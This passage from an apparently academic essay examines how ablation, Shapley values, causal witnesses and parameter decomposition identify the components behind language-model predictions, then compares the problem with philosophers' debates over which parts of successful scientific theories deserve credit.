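The backup name movers behave differently. They added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed, whereas a component that merely stopped opposing the answer would have gone from a negative contribution to about zero. A component can also have a negative gain without opposing the answer. Even among the truth-judging components, one direction in a Mistral head, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, has a gain of −0.083 but an own contribution of 0.302,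 so it supports the right verdict at every dose from +1 to −1.

The law therefore seems to group together components that oppose a prediction less after an ablation and components that support it more. Both responses may be built into the model before any ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, and may need no special mechanism to detect damage. But only the supporting components replace what was lost, so someone trying to delete an ability needs to find them and can usually ignore the opposing ones.

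Ahmad and colleagues studied the law mainly on one task, with a single-word answer, and say that it may not hold for longer outputs. They also concede that a component could be inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, a possibility their results do not rule out.

### Shapley values

If components can substitute for one another, it makes sense to score them together, as the Shapley value does. In the toy model, where the score is a + max(b, c), it gave a, b and c one point each and d nothing. The table shows the calculation, with each row adding a, b and c to an empty model in a different order.

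| Order | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The equal shares depend on which quantity is divided among the parts. If that quantity is 1 for a right answer, meaning a score above 2, and 0 otherwise, then in each order of adding the parts, the one that brings the score above 2 gets all the credit. Part a does this in four of the six orders, and parts b and c in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

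The averaging also treats every order as equally relevant. All of b's credit comes from orders in which c is still missing, but c is never missing in a normal run. In a real network, many of the combinations leave only a few components running, and the model's behaviour then may be a poor guide to how it works when intact. The choice of replacement value matters for the same reasons as in any other ablation.

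GPT-2 small's 144 heads also have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test, so a researcher has to estimate the average from a sample. Gong and colleagues cite Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, who applied this kind of averaging to single neurons in 2020 and called the method Neuron Shapley. The calculation needs only a performance score for each combination of missing parts, so it could also be applied to brain lesions. Those combinations are hard to get in a brain, because an experimenter cannot put a damaged region back and remove a different one.

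### Removing the primary components first

Gong and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is cheaper to answer. Given a set of primary components, which others become more important once that set is gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation, has three steps:

1. Remove a candidate from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary set, then remove the candidate as well, and measure how much further the output changes.
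3. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The method measures change across the whole output distribution, with more weight on likelier tokens, so it doesn't require the right answer. If b is the primary set in the toy model, removing c changes the score by 0 when b is present and by 2 when b is absent, so c's importance grows by 2. Removing a changes the score by 1 in both cases, and removing d changes it by 0, so neither grows in importance.

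Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can have the same activity, gradient and removal effect as a component that does nothing. No score based only on those three quantities can tell the two apart.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name mover heads as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would score 0.5.

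| Ranking by | Score for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that were at similar depths to the name movers and did about as much damage when removed. With the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the method scored only 0.40 on average, so general disruption to the model doesn't explain the result with the name movers.

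The figure of 0.941 should be read with caution. The backups were defined by how they respond when the name movers are missing, so a score that measures the same kind of response will naturally recover them. Gong and colleagues report that a measure closer to the original definition does even better, at 0.971.

In a more independent test, they removed the name movers and prevented other heads from responding by holding them at their outputs from the intact run. Holding the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads from their own ranking lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the figure for random heads varied a lot. The heads that the method finds therefore account for much of the compensation.

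Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. In GPT-2 small, growth in importance agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method chose completed a circuit better than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it also worked better than adding the next most likely heads of the same type.

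The method also depends on knowing which components are primary. Self-repair hides primary components as well as backups, so a researcher who starts by removing one component at a time may not know which heads to remove first.

### Holding the backups still

An experimenter can stop the backups from responding without removing them, by holding them at their normal values while removing the primary component. In the theory of actual causation, these fixed components are called witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 small in *Slaying the Hydra*. They measured how much of the logit difference disappeared when they patched each group of heads with its activity on an altered prompt.

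| Heads patched | Other heads free to respond | With witnesses held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

With the other heads free to respond, the backups look five times as important as the heads they are supposed to back up. With witnesses, they look less important than those heads. The 0.74 also confirms that the backups are active even in the intact model, since patching inactive heads would have had no effect.

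The toy model shows what each method can detect. The table compares the original version with the backup version, in which c outputs 0 as long as b is active.

| Score | Original: b | Original: c | Backup version: b | Backup version: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the part is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth in that loss once the other part is gone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
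| Loss with the other part held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

To find that b contributed to the prediction in the backup version and c did not, the experimenter has to hold the other part still when testing each one. Shapley values and conditional co-ablation cannot distinguish the two versions, because they use only the scores after removals, which are identical in both. But holding the other part still gives both parts 0 in the original version, so the experimenter also has to remove them together.

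In a real model, nobody knows in advance which components to hold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many choices, both of the set to patch and of the witnesses to hold fixed. Even that is too slow for a large model, so they developed a search method called JuntaLearner:

1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each set, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Some later heads can serve as witnesses.
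3. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that belong to damaging sets, and repeat.
4. Start with large sets, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and shrink them gradually to separate the important heads from the rest.
5. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded along the way.

They compared it with other methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score below is an average over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones, and higher scores are better. Specificity is the damage to the target task minus the average damage to the other tasks.

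| Method | Loss when the circuit is removed | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than patching heads individually, which ignores interactions. Its lead is larger in the top row partly because the settings there were chosen for scoring best. On the largest model, it was much faster than exact patching, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes.

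Training on sets of heads improved all three scores compared with training on single heads, so combinations matter. Witnesses, which are heads held fixed, helped less. Holding every eligible head fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only specificity in Qwen3. One likely reason is that the tests let the rest of the model respond to a removal. A ranking that puts the name movers first correctly places the heads that do most of the copying, but the backup heads can take over when those heads are removed.

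### Does a silent backup contribute?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that would compensate if the first were removed. Rushing and Nanda raise a similar puzzle about an attention head that has a large direct effect but whose removal changes nothing. The head could be irrelevant, or it could be important but compensated for.

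One can argue that a silent backup did not contribute because nothing it produced reached the answer. In the backup version of the toy model, c outputs 0 and all of the score of 3 comes from a and b. If c had been missing from the start, every value in the calculation would have been the same. So c is not an actual cause of the score, and most people judge Billy the same way when Suzy's rock has already broken the bottle.

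Arguably, c did contribute. A model that gives the right answer on thousands of prompts may do so partly because c takes over whenever b fails. If so, an explanation that mentions only b is incomplete, and it would mislead a developer who deletes b and expects the behaviour to disappear. Shapley values give b and c equal credit because they include the effect c would have if b were absent.

These arguments support different claims. For a single prediction, the case for leaving c out of the explanation seems stronger, because c's availability as a backup explains why the answer would have survived the removal of b, not how the model reached it. For an ability that the model shows across many inputs, c belongs in the explanation if it takes over from b on some of them. If c acts only when an experimenter removes b, it matters for editing the model but has played no part in the model's successes.

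The name-moving heads in GPT-2 small are an easier case, because their backups already contributed to the right answer in the intact model and contributed more once the name movers were removed. The counterweights differ from these backups because they oppose the right verdict. Removing one changes the score, so it is not idle, but the model reaches the right verdict despite it.

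## Dividing a model into parts that can be tested

Every experiment so far started from a list of parts, and a different list can lead to a different conclusion. In the toy model, whose score is a + max(b, c), b and c each seem to have no effect on the score when tested separately, but they do affect it when tested as a single part. A real model's architecture defines some parts, such as attention heads and neurons. Others, such as directions in the model's activity or pieces of its weight matrices, have to be found.

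### Features that share neurons

One reason to look beyond neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several of them. Elhage and colleagues introduced a very small example in 2022. The input is five numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are usually zero. The network has to reproduce the five numbers after squeezing them through two hidden units:

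output = ReLU(WᵀWx + bias)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column is an arrow in the plane that shows what one feature adds to the two hidden units. After training, the five arrows can point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose each arrow has length 1.2, the first lies along the axis of the first hidden unit, and the bias is −0.45. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero, the first output is 1.44 − 0.45 = 0.99. The two neighbouring outputs are just below zero before ReLU and the other two are lower, so ReLU sets all four to zero. The network can therefore handle five features with two hidden units, as long as they rarely occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, their outputs are zero and the output for feature 2 is 0.44, even though feature 2 is absent.

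The table shows what happens when we remove either a hidden unit or a column of W.

| Part removed | Output when feature 1 is present | Output when feature 2 is present |
|---|---|---|
| none | feature 1 at 0.99 | feature 2 at 0.99 |
| first hidden unit | nothing | feature 2 at 0.85, and feature 3 wrongly at 0.35 |
| second hidden unit | feature 1 at 0.99 | nothing |
| column 1 | nothing | feature 2 at 0.99 |
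| column 2 | feature 1 at 0.99 | nothing |

The same ten weights can be divided by hidden unit into two parts or by column into five. Both hidden units are used for every feature except the first, but only one column is used whenever a single feature is present.

### Neurons or learned features

Sparse autoencoders try to recover such features by rewriting a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. To ablate a set S of these features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their contributions and let the later layers run on the result:

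new activity = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S

Here h is the original activity, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. This removes one feature without silencing the neurons it shares with other features.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks. The sum of the features never matches the model's activity exactly, which leaves an error term that is hard to interpret. A longer list of features can also split one feature into several narrower ones, so whether a feature seems important to a prediction may depend on how long a list the researcher chose.

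The usual argument for learned features is that circuits made of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have", not "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of phrases. Then, on 40 new pairs, they kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their averages.

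About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two positions in the text as two. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also ranked neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients, which closed the remaining gap with sparse-autoencoder circuits.

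A suggested reason that neurons work better is that the block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, while nothing comparable distinguishes the individual entries of the block's output.

This is good evidence against the claim that neuron circuits must be large, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single role. The pentagon network has a complete circuit of two hidden units, neither of which represents just one feature. The 200 neurons also seem to depend on the attention heads, which the test apparently left running. And the test sentences followed fixed patterns, whereas Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits for a task varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

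Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model outputs the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and put them in six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any one of five of these groups altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model output the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

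### Pieces of weight matrices

Parameter decomposition makes the ablation test part of the search for components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, summed over the subcomponents c

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity points along one direction, V_c, and writes a proportional amount along another, U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

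Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which limits how much of it an experimenter can remove without changing the output. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0.95, the mask can remove up to 5% of it, and if g is 0, the mask can remove any amount. A small trained network predicts g for each subcomponent, because measuring it directly would take too many runs.

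Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

1. **The pieces must add up to the original.** The first loss is the average squared difference between each original weight and the corresponding sum over subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit.
2. **Random ablations must leave the output unchanged.** Write f(x | W) for the original output and f(x | W′) for the output with masked weights. The second loss is D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)), averaged over random masks, where D measures how far apart two outputs are. One random draw per training step is enough in practice.
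3. **The same must hold one layer at a time.** The third loss repeats the second with masks in only one layer, then averages over layers. This gives a less noisy training signal.
4. **Importance must be low.** The fourth loss is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive power p.

The second and third losses penalise the method for marking a needed part as unimportant. Without the fourth, the method could keep both losses low by giving every part an importance of 1.

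The method worked well on networks whose mechanisms Bushnaq and colleagues already knew. On the pentagon network, it used only five of the 20 available subcomponents, and these matched the five columns of W almost exactly. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method split its first matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, each using several neurons. It split the second matrix into 50 subcomponents that were all active together, so they seem to form a single larger part.

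Redundant parts are a problem for this definition. Suppose the toy model's four parts are subcomponents. If a and b have importance 1, the score stays at 3 however much of c and d we remove, so the decomposition passes. It also passes if a and c have importance 1. Giving a, b and c all an importance of 1 would only add to the fourth loss. The method therefore favors calling either b or c idle, but gives no basis for choosing between them.

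Importance also differs from counterfactual dependence. In this example, b can have importance 1 even though removing it alone changes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this can happen in real networks because of self-repair.

### Why every larger set must also work

Most circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once. Parameter decomposition is stricter, because the remaining parts must reproduce the output no matter which of the unimportant parts are removed.

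Suppose the toy model's score also includes two constant parts, e = 5 and f = −5. Removing both leaves the score at 3, so both could appear idle in a test that removes them together. Removing f alone raises the score to 8. Under the stricter rule, both parts are important.

A decomposition could also pass the weaker test without describing the network at all. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, imagine one component for each training input, built to give the right output on that input and marked as unimportant on all others. A further component makes them all sum to the original weights. Switching on only the important component always gives the right output, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. The stricter rule excludes it because switching on components for other inputs would spoil the output.

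The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the answer to one prompt and another set explains the answer to a second prompt, the two sets together should still give both answers.

### Choosing the worst ablations

Nobody can test every combination of ablations, and random ones can miss the harmful cases. Suppose there are 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and half add 0.01 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.01, so their total effect is zero. With random masks, the total typically stays within about 0.1 of zero, but removing only the subcomponents that subtract raises it to 5.

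Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random masks could do worse than random guessing on masks chosen to be harmful. Their newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes an adversarial step that adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. It also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, which discourages it from combining unrelated functions in one subcomponent.

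The example with 1,000 subcomponents also shows how an opponent can be too strong. Features in superposition always interfere slightly, and an opponent that picks the worst combination for each input could add up these small errors until almost everything looked important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the opponent use the same values of r on every text in a batch when they test a decomposition, so it must find flaws that affect many inputs.

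### What the method found in a language model

VPD divided 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents running. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

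| What runs | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Randomly masked subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping about 2% of the subcomponents in use therefore preserves much of the model's ability but loses most of what it learned later in training.

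A head can be the wrong unit to test. For example, one pair of subcomponents in the second layer makes the model attend to recent words, and both have weights in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pair, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing heads one at a time would have split this behaviour into several pieces.

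The clearest evidence for adversarial tests comes from the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction. The first search only removed everything outside the chosen set, and the second also used random and adversarial masks.

| Search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these | Probability under adversarial masks |
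|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial masks | 6 | 89.5% | below 0.05% |
| With adversarial masks | 150 | about 100% | 44.3% |

The six subcomponents form two plausible routes, one that carries information that "princess" is female and another that detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. They also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, so they fail when the opponent switches some of those parts back on. Oskin's eight-component sets, which worked after he zeroed the opposing contributions, may have the same weakness.

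Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that searches without adversarial masks are likely to give a misleadingly simple picture of a model. That seems right if the aim is to list everything the prediction relies on. The six subcomponents still correctly answer the narrower question of which parts can produce "her" by themselves. The set of 150 is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lower the probability of "her" below its original value.

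They also used the decomposition to edit the model, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, as in ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result and disturbed other predictions less. They had picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

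### Does the decomposition describe the model?

One objection is that importance is itself the output of a trained network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the network that predicted a subcomponent's importance received only that subcomponent's activity as input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that such a predictor would have to treat two occurrences of "bank" in a text alike, even if only the second mattered. VPD's predictor receives activity from the whole model and the whole text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses, so it could rely on complicated patterns that are no easier to understand than the model.

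Bushnaq and colleagues answer that ablations check the predictions. If the predictor marks a necessary part as unimportant, the masks damage the output and the loss rises. This safeguard depends on how thoroughly the opponent searches for damaging masks. After 20 steps of search, the masked model's output differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential to the model's normal behaviour.

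They agree that the decomposition should be more robust, but suggest judging it by the ablations someone might realistically perform. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but it is much weaker than the original requirement that every combination be harmless.

Training could also produce subcomponents that pass the test without matching how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues have two good replies to this worry. First, the subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original weights and run in the original architecture. Second, the method doesn't use more subcomponents just because more are available. When they varied the number available from half the usual number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks using a list of learned features, used nearly all the features available.

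Transcoders' errors also depended more on the test conditions than VPD's did. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on the original model's activity and others on activity that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Each kind did well under its own conditions, but its errors were 3 to 20 times larger under the other's. VPD's errors were about the same under both, although the best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for.

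However, when Bushnaq and colleagues reran VPD from different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was only 0.28, on a scale where identical subcomponents score 1 and untrained ones score 0.01. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a piece can be called idle only relative to a particular decomposition.

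The method also needs parts that are sometimes inactive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expects the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them on every token.

Finally, the method requires a lot of computation. Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. By a common rule of thumb for estimating training computation, the importance predictor alone would have needed about twice as much as the original training. Using neurons as the parts requires no such training, which is a considerable advantage in large models. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for the data relevant to one behaviour, which would find fewer of its parts but might take much less computation.

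## Which parts of a successful theory its success supports

The parts of a scientific theory are claims, such as "light is a wave" or "the planets attract one another". A scientist combines several claims to predict the result of an experiment. A correct prediction seems to be a reason to believe the theory, but it is less clear which of the claims it supports. Philosophers of science have argued about this for more than forty years, and their difficulties resemble those of ablation experiments. None of the philosophers below compares theories with neural networks, and they might not accept the analogy.

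### From whole theories to working posits

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, scientific realists hold that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including aspects that nobody can observe. Their main argument, the no-miracles argument, is that it would be a miracle if a theory made so many correct predictions without being at least roughly true. Precise predictions make the argument more persuasive. *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai 2021) gives an example from quantum electrodynamics. The theory put a quantity related to the electron's magnetism at 1,159,652,359 (in units of 10⁻¹²), and experiments found 1,159,652,410. By one calculation, the probability of coming that close by chance was about 5 in 100 million. But this calculation assumes that a false theory does no better than a random guess, and a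 theory that is wrong about one thing can be right about everything else.

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that succeeded in their day and that scientists now reject. They included theories that posited phlogiston, a substance released by burning materials; caloric, a fluid that makes things hot; and the luminiferous ether, a medium that carries light. Many philosophers use such examples in a pessimistic induction, which infers that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false because many past ones did. Lyons (2016), in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, thinks the examples work better in a deductive argument. If success guaranteed truth, no false theory would succeed, but some have. This argument needs only a few examples, although a realist who thinks that success only makes truth likely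 can accept some exceptions.

Realists responded by raising the standard for success, and they now usually require novel predictions. *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera* (Lyons, 2006) divides these into two kinds. Some describe a phenomenon that nobody knew about at the time. Others describe a known phenomenon that scientists did not use in constructing the theory, much as a test set contains data not used to train a model. But some false theories have made successful novel predictions too.

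Realists also stopped defending whole theories. In 1993 Philip Kitcher proposed that success supports only a theory's working posits, the claims scientists use to make its predictions. He contrasted these with presuppositional posits, which scientists assume because the working posits seem to require them. Egg notes in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?* that Kitcher later called the presuppositional posits "idle wheels". Defending only some parts of a theory is now known as selective realism.

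Stathis Psillos gave a more exact test in 1999. A claim H contributes essentially to a prediction if:

1. H entails the prediction when combined with the theory's other hypotheses and some auxiliary assumptions.
2. The other hypotheses and assumptions do not entail it without H.
3. No other available hypothesis could take H's place. A replacement must be compatible with the rest, potentially explanatory and not ad hoc.

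The second condition is a removal test, like ablation. The third is stricter because it also excludes a claim if something else could have replaced it.

### Fresnel's ether

The standard test case is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, from the early nineteenth century. Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, describes two main achievements. First, Fresnel worked out mathematically how light spreads round obstacles. His theory implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which nobody had noticed before, and experimenters then found it. Second, he and François Arago suggested that light waves are transverse, meaning that they vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. This explained why some materials transmit only light of a particular polarisation. It also led to the Fresnel equations,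 which give the share of light that a surface reflects. For light that hits the surface head-on, the share is

R = ((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how much each slows light down. For air (1.0) and ordinary glass (1.5), R is (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, so the glass reflects 4% of the light.

Fresnel also assumed that light waves travel through an ether that fills all of space, because a wave seemed to need a medium. In the mature version of James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is an electromagnetic wave that needs no medium. Physicists still use the Fresnel equations but have given up the ether.

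Selective realists explain the success of Fresnel's theory of light in different ways. John Worrall argues that Fresnel's equations describe the structure of light correctly, but that Fresnel was wrong about what light is. Psillos objects that physicists kept more than the equations, including the principles that energy is conserved and that light travels at a finite speed. Kitcher thinks Fresnel could have made all his predictions without assuming the ether or any other medium.

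Fresnel's reflection formula does not mention an ether, but he may still have needed one to derive it. Physicists went on treating the ether as essential for decades after him. *Scientific Realism and the Divide et Impera Strategy* (2022) uses the history of the ether, including physicists' assessments of it around 1900, to argue that while scientists still accept a theory, nobody is likely to separate the parts responsible for its success from the rest.

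### The problem of hindsight

Kyle Stanford made a related objection in 2006. Realists use the current theory to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise that the parts they credit with the success turn out to be true. Peters replies that this match is not guaranteed, because the surviving parts might not be enough to explain the old theory's success. He concedes that a satisfactory explanation is much easier to construct in hindsight, and concludes that realists need a criterion they could have applied at the time.

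Psillos's test may be such a criterion. Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, points out that the test mentions neither truth nor later theories, so Stanford's objection does not apply to it. But Lyons finds the test too vague to use, partly because it does not specify when a replacement has to be available. He also complains that Psillos never applies the test to his own historical cases. Psillos relies instead on which claims survived and which scientists said they believed.

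Scientists' own statements are not a reliable guide to which parts of a theory its success supports. Psillos argues that the conservation of heat, which caloric theory implied, was not essential to Sadi Carnot's explanation of heat engines. Yet Carnot wrote that experiments had verified the conservation of heat in many cases. He may have been wrong about what the evidence supported, but then his opinion can't show which parts of his theory were responsible for its success.

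Stanford also argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. Fresnel did not consider a wave without a medium, so he could not have recognised the ether as dispensable. Some claims may seem indispensable now only because no one has thought of an alternative. Kitcher compares our position to that of an author who believes each claim in her book but expects one of them to be wrong. Egg thinks this comparison underestimates the problem, because Stanford's argument concerns theoretical science in particular and not just ordinary human error.

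Egg's own proposal is to believe in a posit only if scientists can show that it causes particular events that would not otherwise have occurred. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 because some energy seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay. Enrico Fermi then built a successful theory on it, and by about 1950 most physicists accepted the particle without direct evidence, much as their predecessors had accepted the ether. In the mid-1950s Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected neutrinos by their effects. A neutrino that hits a proton can produce two other particles, which cause a characteristic double signal in a detector. Reines and Cowan checked whether anything else could have produced either half of the signal.

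Egg argues that it is much easier to list the possible causes of a signal than the possible theories of matter. That seems right, and his requirement is close to the interventionist idea of causation that many experiments on networks rely on. But it supports less than many realists want. Egg admits that meeting it may show only that something with these effects exists, without showing what it is.

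### False claims behind true predictions

Lyons presents a harder problem for selective realists, because his examples concern false claims that scientists used to make novel predictions. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that planets stay still unless something pushes them, that the sun is divine and lies at the centre of the universe, and that it emits rays that push the planets round. From these beliefs he inferred that the sun spins in the same direction as the planets orbit, and faster than any of them orbits. He published this prediction in 1609. Two or three years later, Johannes Fabricius and Galileo saw sunspots moving and concluded that the sun spins.

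The discovery of Neptune in 1846 is a more familiar success. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain irregularities in Uranus's motion. The table gives some of the values they assumed or derived, as Lyons reports them in his three papers.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, in Earth masses | 35.7 | 50 | about 17 |
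| Eccentricity of the orbit | 0.108 | 0.121 | about 0.009 |
| Direction of the orbit's closest point to the sun | 284°45′ | 299°11′ | 44°58′ |
| Error in the predicted position | 0°52′ | 2°27′ | – |

The astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted, although Le Verrier's orbit for the planet was badly wrong. Such a prediction can succeed when errors offset one another. For example, a heavier planet further away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter one nearby.

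Lyons adds examples from twentieth-century physics. In 1917 Willem de Sitter described a universe that contained no matter. He used it to predict that light from very distant objects would shift towards the red. Edwin Hubble referred to this prediction when he reported such shifts in 1929. De Sitter wrote in 1930 that his solution was not even approximately true of the actual universe.

Lyons thinks that a theory's success should count in favour of every claim that actually led the scientist to the prediction, including mystical beliefs. He rejects Psillos's third condition because the existence of a replacement for H doesn't affect whether H contributed. Lyons's criterion resembles actual causation, which counts b as a cause in the backup version of the toy model even though c could replace it. Psillos's criterion is closer to counterfactual dependence, which doesn't count b as a cause in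 that version.

But a claim can lead a scientist to a prediction without its truth explaining the prediction's success. Peters notes that scientists usually explore several blind alleys first, so even ideas they have rejected may have helped them on the way. Alai argues that the no-miracles argument supports only what is needed to explain the success. He replaces Psillos's third condition with a simpler one: no proper part of H would be enough to yield the prediction with the same auxiliary assumptions. Suppose Newton had said that a demigod inside each body attracts the demigods in other bodies with a force

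F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. This would have predicted everything that his actual theory did. But the force law is a proper part of it and is enough for the predictions, so their success would give no support to the demigods.

Kepler's case is harder. The weaker claim that the sun and planets turn in the same direction would have been enough to predict which way the sun spins. It is also true, because they formed from the same rotating cloud. But it is hardly more than the prediction itself. If realists can always retreat to a claim this weak, they can deal with any counterexample, but they are left with very little of the theory to believe. Peters warns that the retreat could continue until only the observations remained.

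### Doing work without deserving belief

Peter Vickers accepts that a false claim can contribute to a derivation. In a passage that Alai quotes, he argues that a claim does not deserve belief if it contributes only by entailing a weaker claim that would have been enough. Suppose someone predicts that a lift will not move because its load is 50 kg over the limit. The lift does not move, but the load is only 20 kg over. The prediction required only that the load be too heavy, not that it be 50 kg over. Strevens's kairetic account similarly weakens the statements in an explanation.

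Vickers's historical example is Niels Bohr's prediction of the colours of light that ionised helium emits. Bohr assumed that electrons travel round the nucleus on certain permitted orbits. Physicists now think electrons have no such paths, but they still think electrons in an atom can have only certain energies. The assumption about energies was enough for Bohr's derivation. Vickers thinks Bohr could have noticed this, even if he could not have imagined electrons with fixed energies and no orbits. If so, scientists do not always have to wait for a better theory to identify claims that their evidence does not support.

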